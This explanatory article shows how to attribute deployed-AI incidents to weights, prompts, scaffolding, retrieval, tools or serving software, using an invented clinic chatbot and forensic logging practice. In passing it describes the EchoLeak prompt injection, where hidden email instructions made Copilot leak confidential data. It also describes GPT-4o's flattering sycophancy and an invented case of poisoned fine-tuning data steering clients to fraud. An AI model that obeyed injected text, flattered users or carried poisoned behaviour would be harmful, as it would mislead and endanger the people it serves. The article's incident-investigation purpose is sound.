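# Attributing AI deployment incidents to the model, its version, the prompt or the surrounding system

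## What a deployed AI system consists of

A deployed AI system is a product built around a trained model, such as a customer-service chatbot, a programming assistant or a symptom checker on a clinic's website. The model is a large network whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Many other parts sit between the user's input and the reply, and different companies own them and change them at different times. When the product harms somebody, an investigator has to find out which parts contributed. That finding, stated with a degree of confidence, is an attribution. A misattribution names the wrong part, or names a right one but omits another without which the harm would not have happened. It leads people to repair the wrong thing. For example, a company might retrain its model when the bad advice came from an outdated document, which would remain in the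 system.

The word "incident" has a nearly agreed meaning in this field. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to harm. Four kinds of harm count: harm to people's health, harm to property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of human rights or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. A hazard is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

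Under the definition, psychological harm counts as harm to health. "Use" includes misuse, deliberate or not, so an event can be an incident even if the user made a reckless request. Near misses count as hazards, and hazards can lie in a system's design, training or operating context as well as in the model. The definition requires only that the AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly, so calling an event an incident does not identify which part was at fault.

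Other bodies define incidents differently. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts alleged harms and near harms as incidents, while the European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" in which harm has occurred. The same near miss can therefore be recorded as an incident under one definition and a hazard under another.

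### One message, followed through

Suppose a chain of clinics, the deployer, runs a chat assistant on its website. It rents the model from a provider, a company that trains models and lets others call them over the internet. (In products such as ChatGPT, the provider and the deployer are the same company.) A patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Her tablets are lisinopril. The assistant should advise her to check with a pharmacist or doctor first, because ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and strain the kidneys.

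The deployer's own code, which engineers call the scaffolding or harness, receives the message, runs tools and handles the output. It also builds the model's input, a single long text that it assembles anew for every reply. The patient's question may be the shortest part of that text.

That text begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer places before anything the user writes. Here it might tell the assistant to answer only from approved leaflets and never to change a dose. A few lines can greatly change how an assistant behaves. In May 2025, for example, a modification to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

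The next component is the conversation history. A model retains nothing between replies, so the scaffolding sends the earlier turns again each time. The input has a maximum length, called the context window, so in a long conversation the scaffolding drops or condenses old turns. If the patient mentioned a kidney problem forty messages ago, the model may no longer receive that message, even though she can still scroll up and read it.

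The scaffolding may also add stored memory, a set of notes from earlier conversations (such as "takes lisinopril"). Memory helps here, but it can also contribute to a failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that memory had in some cases made a ChatGPT model's excessive agreeableness worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

The scaffolding also retrieves documents. It searches the clinic's library of leaflets and pastes the closest passages into the input. If a leaflet is out of date, even a sound model will repeat the old advice. If the search covers web pages or email, strangers can put text into the model's input. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Hidden instructions in an incoming email could make the model reveal confidential data. Microsoft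 fixed the weakness after researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues could not fully determine how the scaffolding had failed because its design is not public.

For each position in its reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model's weights stay fixed during this computation, but the provider can replace them. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of launch, each with new training and all under the same name.

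The weights also need machines to run on and code to run them, called serving software. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and sells them directly, through Amazon and through Google, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Two customers who request the same model may therefore be served by different hardware.

The serving software chooses the actual words, partly at random. Suppose that after "Taking ibuprofen with lisinopril is", the model gives "not" a probability of 0.90, "something" (as in "something to ask your pharmacist about") 0.07, "safe" 0.025, and all other words 0.005 combined. With a cut-off of 0.99, one of the two values that Anthropic calls typical, the software adds up the probabilities from the highest down until the total reaches at least 0.99, then discards the remaining words. This leaves three words, since 0.90 + 0.07 + 0.025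 = 0.995. The software then draws one of them at random, weighted by probability, and picks "safe" with probability 0.025/0.995, or about once in forty draws.

If the deployer lowers the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, from 1 to 0.5, the answer can change even though the weights and input stay the same. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so at 0.5 it squares them. "Not" rises to about 0.993 and passes the cut-off alone, so "safe" can no longer appear at that point in the sentence. Changing this one number in a configuration file reduces the rate of this particular bad answer from one patient in forty to none.

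The model's output may also contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to look up the patient's prescriptions. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. A single reply can take many such rounds. Ezell and colleagues describe a support assistant that normally consults a customer's order history but sometimes hits a request limit, gets nothing back and offers generic advice. In the clinic, the look-up times out and the patient receives a general answer about ibuprofen that is fine for most people but wrong for her, with nothing in the reply to show that the look-up failed.

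The last components are the output filters, which are often smaller models trained to recognise forbidden content. They can block or replace a reply. The provider and the deployer may each run their own filters, and tightening one can make the whole assistant suddenly seem evasive.

Control over these parts, and sight of them, divides roughly as follows. The intervals are typical ones for commercial products, and contracts vary.

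| Part | Who controls it | How often it changes | Who can see a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Deployer | Any day, within minutes | Deployer's staff; users only if the deployer publishes it |
| Scaffolding | Deployer | With each software release, often weekly | Deployer's staff |
| Conversation history | User and model write it; scaffolding trims it | Every turn | User sees the text but not the trimming |
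| Stored memory | The product writes it from what the user says | After any conversation | User, if the product displays it |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer for its own library; third parties for web pages and email | Whenever someone edits a page | The editor; deployer if it logs the retrieved passages |
| Model weights | Provider | Every few months | Provider; deployer if the version name changes |
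| Serving software | Provider, or the cloud company that resells the model | Weekly or more often | Almost always the provider alone |
| Word-choice and other settings | Deployer, within the provider's limits | Seldom | Whoever sets them |
| Tools | Deployer, and the third parties that run the services | On the third party's schedule | Third party; deployer if it logs errors |
| Output filters | Provider and deployer, each for its own | Without notice | The filter's owner; users notice refusals |

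Incidents are hard to attribute mostly because each party can see only part of the system, as the last column shows. The patient sees her own words and the reply. The clinic's engineers can see the assembled input if they log it, but they can't see the provider's machines. The provider can see its machines, but its privacy rules may keep its engineers from reading the conversation. Anthropic gave this as one reason its 2025 faults were hard to investigate. Sidhu and colleagues say that no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm.

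### The hazard log

Safety engineers keep track of such parts and their failures in a hazard log, a maintained record of a system's hazards, their causes, the controls against them and the evidence that the controls work. In England a standard called DCB0129 requires makers of health software for the national health service to keep one. NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, the standard's official page, describes its purpose as helping manufacturers "evidence the clinical safety of their products"; a consultation on improving it ran until 11 September 2026. An entry for the clinic's assistant, with invented details, could look like this:

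| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Assistant tells a patient that a medicine is safe to combine with one she already takes, when it is not |
| Possible harm | Kidney injury; loss of blood-pressure control |
| Known causes | Prescription look-up fails and the reply goes out anyway; leaflet is out of date; random word choice occasionally yields "safe" |
| Controls | Scaffolding refers the patient to a pharmacist whenever the look-up fails; pharmacy team reviews leaflets every quarter; temperature stays at 0.5 |
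| Evidence | 3 March: 2,000 test questions with the look-up switched off, every reply referred the patient; 2,000 with it on, no reply said "safe"; leaflet review signed 28 February |
| Versions tested | Dated model identifier, system prompt revision 31, scaffolding release 4.2 |
| Owner | Clinical safety officer; next review 1 June |

If a patient later comes to harm even though the look-up was working and the leaflet was current, the entry does not give the cause, and someone has to find it.

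### Why the model gets the blame

Users who meet a fault in a system like this tend to report that the AI got worse, whichever part is responsible. In April 2025 the cause was new weights. OpenAI had put a newly trained GPT-4o into ChatGPT without announcing it in advance, and the new version flattered people and validated their anger. In August and September 2025 the cause was serving software, when three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's replies. In March 2026 it was a product setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* says that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, from "high" to "medium" to make it respond faster. Users may also report a decline when nothing in the system has changed. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?* reports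 a study in which users judged the same pairs of unchanged models more harshly month after month.

Programmers' usual debugging habits are poorly suited to sorting these cases. When a conventional program breaks, it often leaves an error message that programmers can use to start looking for the cause. A language model that goes wrong still returns fluent text, and the server records a successful request. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in running the services, and bad medical advice written fluently is presumably even harder for a monitor to catch.

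Another habit is to rerun the failing input and close the report if it works. A single rerun would miss the one-in-forty word above thirty-nine times out of forty. Serving faults can be more erratic. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A rerun may also test a different system. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff missed the Claude Code faults partly because they were using different builds from the public one.

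The model is the part of a deployed AI system with a well-known name. On 27 October 2026, while still investigating an incident, OpenAI opened an entry on its public status page headed *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The heading may describe only a symptom, but readers will take it for a diagnosis. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the models "were not to blame" for the Claude Code complaints and that the fault lay in the harness around them. The harness is not always at fault, though, and in an April 2025 incident the problem was in the weights.

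So the order of the work matters. Investigators first settle what will count as a cause when several parts each had to fail. Next they secure the logs and version records, because companies delete logs on a schedule and most of the parts in the table keep changing. Then they replay the failing input repeatedly to get a failure rate. With that rate they can test the parts group by group, starting with the weights and serving software, then the system prompt and settings, then retrieval, memory and tools. They also check whether the users, or what the users ask for, changed. If the harm grew out of a long conversation, they read the transcript to see who introduced the harmful content and who escalated it, and consider who is responsible. Finally, they weigh what the company, the family or a vendor claims about the cause, and record the finding in the hazard log.

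## Defining the cause when several things were needed

Suppose the clinic's assistant has begun wrongly telling more patients that a medicine is safe to take with their own. In the same week, the provider replaced the model and the clinic's staff rewrote the system prompt to shorten replies. The engineers still have both models and both prompts, so they can run the same patient questions many times through each of the four combinations and count the harmful replies per 1,000. The figures here are invented.

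| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 3 |
| New model | 2 | 20 |

The clinic's managers will ask whether the model or the prompt caused the rise. Nobody can answer this as asked, because it doesn't specify what to compare either one with, and because the answer depends on how the managers want to use it.

### The counterfactual test

Under the usual counterfactual test, a part counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred, or would have been less likely, had that part been different and everything else stayed the same. Lawyers call the first condition the "but-for" test, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that someone who sues an AI company has to meet it. The second condition matters because the software picks words partly at random. Even the old system gave one harmful reply per 1,000, so some patients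 who got bad advice from the new system would have got it anyway.

The rates give a rough answer for a single patient. With both changes in place, 20 replies per 1,000 are harmful, and with the old prompt restored, 2 are. If the new prompt never prevents a harmful reply that the old one would have allowed, about 18 of every 20 harmful replies would have been harmless under the old prompt, so the prompt passes the test with 90% probability. The same calculation for the old model gives 17 of 20, or 85%. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because a harm can need several things at once.

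The result also depends on what the investigator replaces the part with. With the new prompt, the new model gives 20 harmful replies per 1,000, which is worse than the previous version's 3 but better than the 25 a rival model would give. The investigator can also compare the system with its specification. If the clinic's specification forbids the assistant from ever calling a combination safe, the target is zero, and even the old system's single harmful reply per 1,000 is a failure. A comparison with the previous version would not reveal that fault, because the old system had it too.

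The specification also helps identify which omissions could be causes. Countless things were absent when the patient got her bad answer, and most are irrelevant. A missing safety check becomes a candidate cause when somebody should have included one. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing systems in which several AI agents work together, ties each absence it considers to a duty.

Before running anything, the investigator should therefore write down the question and decide how large a difference will count. The question might be, "On these patient questions, how much does the new prompt raise the rate of harmful replies, compared with revision 30, with the new model in place?" In *HANSARD* (2026), another design for investigating multi-agent systems, a part qualifies as a cause only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its effect, measured over repeated replays, clears a threshold.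 Every finding must state that threshold. An investigator who picks the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that makes almost any part count as a cause, or one that rules it out.

### When two changes do damage together

The rate rose by 19, from 1 to 20. The new prompt alone adds 2 and the new model alone adds 1. The remaining 16 appear only when both are present. Statisticians call this the interaction (20 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 16).

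An interaction like this could easily arise. Perhaps the old prompt told the assistant to refer every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist, and staff cut that line to save space. The old model usually referred such questions anyway because of its training, but the new model answers directly unless told otherwise. The clinic lost both safeguards in one week, when either one would usually have been enough.

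Something similar may have happened inside GPT-4o's weights in April 2025. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several training changes had each looked beneficial but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". An investigator who swapped the weights would have correctly blamed the new version but would not have known which training change to undo.

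Testing one part at a time gives contradictory totals when parts interact. If the engineers start from the old system and add one change, the prompt contributes 2 and the model 1, for a total of 3 out of a rise of 19. If they start from the new system and undo one change, the prompt accounts for 18 and the model for 17, for a total of 35. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same problem for a failure that needs two bad steps by an AI agent. Depending on what the investigator does with the other step, the two effects sum to about twice the total or to about nothing. Interaction also matters for claims such as xAI's that one of Grok's failures was independent of the underlying model. In the clinic, the prompt's effect is 2 with the old model and 18 with the new one.

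The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to get shares that add up. It averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could have changed. There are two orders here. If the model changes first, it adds 1 (from 1 to 2) and the prompt then adds 18 (from 2 to 20). If the prompt changes first, it adds 2 (from 1 to 3) and the model then adds 17 (from 3 to 20). The model's average is (1 + 17)/2 = 9 and the prompt's is (18 + 2)/2 = 10, which add up to the full 19.

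The arithmetic is fair to both parts, but it is a poor guide to repairs. Someone who reads "model 9, prompt 10" will naturally expect that restoring the old prompt removes about half the problem. In fact it removes nearly all of it. Two other imaginary systems, both of which also started at 1 harmful reply per 1,000, have exactly the same split:

| System | Rate with both changes | After restoring the old prompt | After restoring the old model | Shapley split (model, prompt) |
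|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic: harm mostly needs both changes | 20 | 2 | 3 | 9, 10 |
| Each change does its own damage | 20 | 10 | 11 | 9, 10 |
| Either change is enough | 20 | 19 | 20 | 9, 10 |

In the clinic, undoing either change nearly solves the problem. If each change does its own damage, undoing one solves about half of it. If either change is enough to cause the problem, undoing one does almost nothing, and the engineers must undo both. A Shapley split cannot distinguish these systems because it divides the interaction equally between the parts. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) makes the general point that Shapley values do not account for interactions. Reporting the four rates, or at least the interaction, next to the split fixes this.

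The but-for test also fails in the last row of the table. The provider can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without its new model, and the clinic can say the same of its prompt. *HANSARD* calls this the laundering problem and proposes comparing how much harm disappears when the investigator removes all the suspected causes together with how much disappears when the investigator removes them one at a time. *AUDITA* instead draws on the NESS test from legal theory, under which a part is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm.

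Each added part with two settings doubles the number of combinations to test, so five parts make 32 combinations and ten make 1,024. A failure that occurs once in a thousand replies may need many thousands of runs per combination to measure. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffolding components and found 183 exceptions to the rule of diminishing returns that would justify picking components one at a time. The interference between components also reversed between a model with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion, so a clinic that tested its scaffolding thoroughly on the old model can't assume that the results hold for the new one. When there are too many combinations to test, engineers will usually have to start with the parts that changed shortly before the incident and test those in pairs.

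### How the purpose changes the answer

For preventing a recurrence, each part's share of the cause matters less than the effect of changing that part. Restoring the old prompt takes the clinic's staff a few minutes and cuts the rate from 20 to 2. Restoring the old model cuts it to 3, but only the provider can keep that model running. Given these numbers, the clinic should restore the prompt, even if everyone agrees that the new model is worse than the old one. It should also note that its safety now depends on one line of text, which the next person to shorten the prompt may delete.

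Legal fault depends on duties as well as causes. A provider might contribute 17 of the 19 extra harmful replies without breaking any duty, for example if it announced the change and told customers to retest. The appropriate comparison for fault is with the system each party ought to have supplied, which may differ from the one it supplied the week before.

Estimating future risk requires facts about other users. Suppose 100 clinics run the new model, 10 with a prompt like the new one and 90 with a prompt like the old one. They would average (10 × 20 + 90 × 2)/100, or 3.8 harmful replies per 1,000. With the old model, the average would be (10 × 3 + 90 × 1)/100, or 1.2. The model change therefore adds 2.6 harmful replies per 1,000 across the provider's customers and 17 per 1,000 at the clinic that had the incident. Both figures are correct, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict the model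 needs the first, while the injured patient's lawyer will be interested in the second.

### Listing the possible causes

The two-by-two table works only if the investigator has thought of the right possible causes. Ezell and colleagues propose three kinds of factor to look for, following the approach of aviation investigators, who trace a crash from the pilot's error back to supervision and company practice.

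System factors are features of the AI agent that stay the same from one use to the next, namely the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, and include an unclear task, a failed tool, and missing, false or malicious information. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly among options or carried out a sound choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to classify behaviour and do not claim that the agent has anything like a human mind.

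Suppose the prescription look-up for the patient on lisinopril timed out, and the scaffolding sent a reply anyway, which called ibuprofen safe without any information about her tablets. The time-out is a contextual factor, sending the reply is a system factor, and calling ibuprofen safe is a cognitive error, a conclusion from insufficient evidence. All three descriptions can apply, since cognitive errors lie closest to the harm and arise from the other two kinds of factor. An engineer can change a prompt or repair a look-up and rerun the question, but can't do the same with "understanding", because it isn't a separate component. Identifying cognitive errors is therefore more useful for recognizing similar incidents than for testing what caused one.

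Ezell and colleagues concede that the line between system and contextual factors can blur. Their example is the reward function, the scoring rule that steers an agent's training, which is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise classifying such a factor in whichever way best helps to find a remedy. That is sensible for a single case, but counts of system and contextual incidents will then partly reflect the habits of the people classifying them.

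Their categories stop at the agent's own action. In a hospital, a person usually reads the output before anything happens to a patient, and Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, also examine that person's part. They adapt the conferences at which surgeons review complications without assigning individual blame. In what they call tool-in-loop attribution, reviewers look for where risk entered or spread, starting with the patient's circumstances and the input. They then follow it through the AI's output, its display, the clinician's reading of it and the action taken, to whether anyone caught the error and how the institution responded. Mui and colleagues want the process to be "blame-free but not accountability-free", so every review ends with a corrective action and names who is responsible for it.

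One of Mui and colleagues' test cases concerns methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week and which can kill if taken daily. A new patient's records gave the dose without a frequency, and her pill bottle was labeled for daily use. When asked for a recommendation, Claude Opus 4.7 advised a refill at that frequency. They classify the trigger (incomplete records and a misleading bottle), the mechanism (deference to a wrong source), the effect on care (a dangerous recommendation that a doctor might accept) and the correction. The corrections include an automatic check on how often the patient takes methotrexate and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. None of them changes the model, although it gave bad advice.

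There is little evidence for the method so far. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five illustrative cases, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, and people who devised a scheme together are likely to apply it the same way. Mui and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated the method prospectively. It also doesn't cover patients who consult consumer chatbots on their own.

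### The objection to a single root cause

Managers, journalists and courts tend to ask for one root cause. Many safety engineers think that asking for one does harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident-analysis method called CAST, which treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators using it work out why the rules, checks and people meant to keep the system safe did not do so. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, lists "root cause seduction" first among common traps. Belief in a root cause gives organisations an illusion of control and leads them to fix symptoms but not the process that produced them, so the same accident happens again. The clinic would fall into this trap if it restored the old prompt and ended its investigation. An analyst using CAST would also ask why staff could publish a new prompt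 without rerunning the safety questions, and why a change of model did not trigger a retest.

Research supports the suspicion that which root cause is found depends a good deal on who looks for it. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a review of eight accident investigation manuals, found that the causes investigators identify reflect the accident model behind their manual. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, point to arbitrary rules for when to stop looking for earlier causes. Staff cut the pharmacist line because they wanted shorter replies, perhaps because patients had complained or an earlier prompt had grown too long. Nothing in that chain marks where to stop. Hollnagel and Macleod, in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, go furthest and call the search for a cause a psychological or social process that can never be entirely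 free of bias. If they are right, this also applies to CAST, since an analyst who looks for weak controls will generally find some.

A related complaint concerns counterfactual reasoning. In a talk presented by Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies how organisations learn from incidents, Johan Bergström, who teaches system safety at Lund University, lists it among three traps for accident investigators. The worry makes most sense for people. "The pilot could have climbed" describes something that never happened and doesn't explain why staying level seemed reasonable at the time. The worry has less force for software, because an engineer can put the old prompt back and count the replies. It would apply fully if a doctor had accepted the methotrexate recommendation, since an investigator who said that she should have noticed the error would not have run any experiment.

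At 20 harmful replies per 1,000, the clinic can't wait for a complete account of its organisation before acting. The measured rate of 2 per 1,000 with the old prompt is enough reason to restore that prompt the same morning, but the inquiry may then end there. Patient Safety Learning's *What you find is not always what you fix* summarises a study of 22 Swedish accident investigators, in which many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which a practical remedy was available. Acting at that level is reasonable, but the clinic's finding should also name the model as a contributor that is still in service, and the missing retest as a fault that restoring the prompt did not repair.

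## Securing logs and version records

The clinic's engineers could fill in their two-by-two table because they still had both prompts and could still call both models, which is not possible after many incidents. By the time a patient's daughter complains, the pharmacy team may have corrected the leaflet, the provider may have retired the model, and a nightly job may have deleted the conversation. An investigator should therefore stop the deletions and copy whatever remains before forming any theory of the cause. How much remains depends mostly on what the system was recording when the incident happened.

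### What to record for each request

Investigators can use the ten records below to distinguish causes that look identical on the patient's screen. Most are recommended by Ezell and colleagues or Sidhu and colleagues.

| Record | What to store | Question the clinic can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The dated name that comes back with the reply | Did the old weights or the new ones answer this patient? |
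| Serving configuration | Provider or reseller, region, speed tier, any backend code | Do the bad replies come from one group of machines? |
| Full assembled input | The whole text sent to the model, after trimming | Did the model ever receive her message about her kidneys? |
| Prompt version | Revision number | Which other patients got the prompt without the pharmacist line? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, cut-off, seed | Could the software have drawn the word "safe" at all? |
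| Retrieved passages and index version | Text of each passage, its source, and the state of the library searched | Did the model repeat a bad leaflet or contradict a good one? |
| Tool calls and results | Request, answer, error, time taken | Did the look-up fail, or did it return lisinopril and the model ignore it? |
| Memory state | The stored notes as they stood at that moment | Did an old note list no regular medicines? |
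| Filter decisions | Which filter ran, on what text, and what it did | Did the model omit the warning, or did a filter cut it? |
| Client version | Build of the website or app | Did she see the whole reply that the server sent? |

The full input already contains the system prompt, but also logging the prompt's revision number lets the clinic count everyone who got revision 31 without opening their conversations. The clinic needs to log the input exactly as it was sent to the model. If it logs only the patient's messages and a prompt template, its engineers will probably rebuild an input that includes the kidney message, which the scaffolding had dropped.

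Settings can also change in the middle of a conversation. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI began letting customers of its Agents API replace the list of tools in a running session. Some replacements take effect at the next call to the model, so two replies in one conversation can be produced with different tools available. The same release made compaction, the condensing of old turns, run in the background by default, including for deployers who had never touched that setting. A log of only the settings they chose would miss this change.

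A record of system changes should also accompany the request logs. Sidhu and colleagues ask for a timestamped, tamper-evident history of model updates, safety-filter changes, tool permissions and deployment approvals. The approvals would show the clinic who agreed to cut the pharmacist line and whether anyone asked for a retest.

### Version names, fingerprints and logging standards

Providers sell models under dated names, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and floating names, which they can redirect to newer models at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to one floating name, chat-latest, on 24 June 2026, and OpenAI updated it again on 7 October. Log entries from 6 and 8 October could therefore both read "chat-latest" but refer to different models. Deployers can't always avoid this. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users ask for a dated version of gpt-5-chat-latest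 because they can't keep the model from changing.

Dated model names are much better evidence, but they have two limits. In a 2023 statement that a forum user quotes in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI promised not to make changes to a pinned model that affect its outputs. That doesn't rule out an accidental fault in the serving software. OpenAI also retires dated models, with at least six months' notice according to *Deprecations*, or three for specialised variants, and less if safety or compliance requires it. In *Clarification needed*, a customer quotes a notice that the GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 will shut down on 10 December 2026, sixteen months later. A lawsuit can easily take longer, so the clinic should run its tests while the model is still available.

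Some providers also return a fingerprint, a short code that represents the backend configuration behind a reply. OpenAI tells customers to watch it for changes, but says replies will only "mostly be identical" even when the fingerprint, seed and settings all match. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, doesn't guarantee repeatable output either. The developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that the field can be empty, and that a new value doesn't reveal what changed. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user made the same call a hundred times in a row and got up to half a dozen values. If that is typical, a mismatch between the incident's fingerprint and today's proves very little. A value that first appears across thousands of requests in the week of the incident would be worth asking the provider about.

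Many deployers will take their list of fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software names its logs and measurements. For a call to a model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation and the provider's name in every case. It recommends recording the temperature and the name of the model that actually answered. Recording instructions, messages, tool results and retrieved documents is optional and off by default, because they are sensitive and bulky. Even a deployer who opts in to recording retrieved documents only has to store an identifier and a relevance score for each, which won't show what the document said at the time of the call.

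OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* field list includes a prompt's name but not its version, and has no fields for the version of the search index, the state of memory or a filter's decision. Some of these may be added. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Until they are, a clinic that follows the defaults would know that its prescription look-up timed out, because the error type is required when an operation fails, but not what the model received instead.

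### Why the logs are missing

Retention limits account for many of the gaps in the logs. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. If a doctor traces a kidney injury to the chatbot six weeks later, the default period will have already passed. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. A clinic has good reason to want such an agreement, but its own log may then be the only copy of what was said before an incident.

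Even where a log exists, engineers may not be allowed to open it, as Anthropic's were not during much of its 2025 investigation. Privacy rules also conflict with complete logging. Sidhu and colleagues want records that trace every input and output, but they also advise against collecting health data unless it is essential. An assistant that answers questions about medicines needs such data, because it has to know which medicines the patient takes. For systems in live use, OpenTelemetry suggests storing conversations separately, with their own access controls, and keeping only references to them in the ordinary log. Engineers could then sort requests by version, error and filter decision, and would need permission only to read the few conversations that matter.

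Logs are also split between companies. To match its own log with those of the provider and the pharmacy service, the clinic has to store the provider's response identifiers and accurate timestamps from the start.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank AI evidence by how fast it decays, adapting a rule that digital investigators have long used for computer memory and disks. The model's intermediate calculations on the chip disappear within or between requests, and they call recovering them afterwards "largely aspirational". The assembled input is usually lost with the request unless someone logs it. Conventional logs, the document index and stored memory last longer, although the index and memory keep changing. Weights and training data last longest.

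For the clinic, this means copying the leaflet index and the patient's stored memory on the first day, before anyone corrects the leaflet, and asking the provider that day to preserve its records. Copying the old system prompt can wait until the afternoon if the engineers keep every revision in version control.

### Who can reach the evidence

The people who need an incident explained are often not the ones best able to explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigators by access. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access covers what surrounds the model in use, such as logs, prompts, the document store and tool records. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and timing. In the clinic's case, the model provider has white-box access, the clinic has grey-box access, and the patient's lawyer has black-box access.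 Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that real access is often more uneven than these categories suggest. For instance, a provider that only rents out its model usually won't have the clinic's leaflet library.

They illustrate the scheme with an invented case. A financial advice firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients toward a fraudulent product over several weeks and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, malicious instructions in the input, a model update or weak controls on the transaction tool.

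| Investigator | What it can do | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box) | Trace the behaviour to particular training examples | Someone poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model | High |
| Advice firm (grey-box) | Replay inputs; compare prompts, documents and tool records | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
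| Regulator (black-box) | Study outputs and build a stand-in model that imitates them | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source could be the model or the input | Low |

The regulator also learns that the provider has since updated the model, so it can't check whether it is testing the system that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a particular output and the model version, settings, documents and serving conditions that produced it.

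They argue that the regulator faces this problem but don't measure it. The argument is sound, because a good model that repeats a wrong leaflet can produce the same sentence as a bad model that ignores a correct one, and someone who sees only that sentence can't tell which happened.

The confidence column is less convincing, because confidence depends on the question as well as on access. The clinic never saw the weights, yet its replays showed that most of the damage occurred when the new model and new prompt were used together. It can be very sure of that without knowing what in the training was responsible. The provider's "high" confidence rating also looks too generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate in large models, and that investigators should treat the results as indicators, not proof of a cause. They add that nobody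 has yet tested their workflow on a body of real investigations.

### Working without the log

An inquiry can continue even if the main log is lost. The clinic can recover the prompt revision from its software release history and the leaflet's wording from a backup. Public changelogs give the dates of the provider's announced updates, and the patient may have a screenshot. The engineers can use these records to rebuild a likely input and run it. If the failure recurs, they know that the system could have failed in this way, but not that it did so in the original incident.

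Suppose the record of prescription look-ups is gone. The clinic tests a rebuilt copy of the assistant and finds 100 harmful replies per 1,000 when the look-up fails and 1 per 1,000 when it works. On an ordinary day, 1% of look-ups fail. (All the figures are invented.) Of 100,000 replies, 1,000 follow a failed look-up, and 100 of those are harmful, as are 99 of the other 99,000. So if the clinic has only one harmful reply to go on, the chance that the look-up failed is 100/199, or about one half, even though a failure makes harm a hundred times more likely.

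Now suppose the pharmacy service's own records show an outage from 14:00 to 14:20 in which half of all look-ups failed, and the patient's screenshot is timed at 14:07. Of every 1,000 replies in that window, the 500 that followed failed look-ups would include 50 harmful ones, and the 500 that followed successful look-ups would include 0.5 on average. The chance that a failed look-up preceded her reply is therefore 50/50.5, or 99%. The outage record and the screenshot's timestamp, neither of which concerns the model, nearly make up for the missing record.

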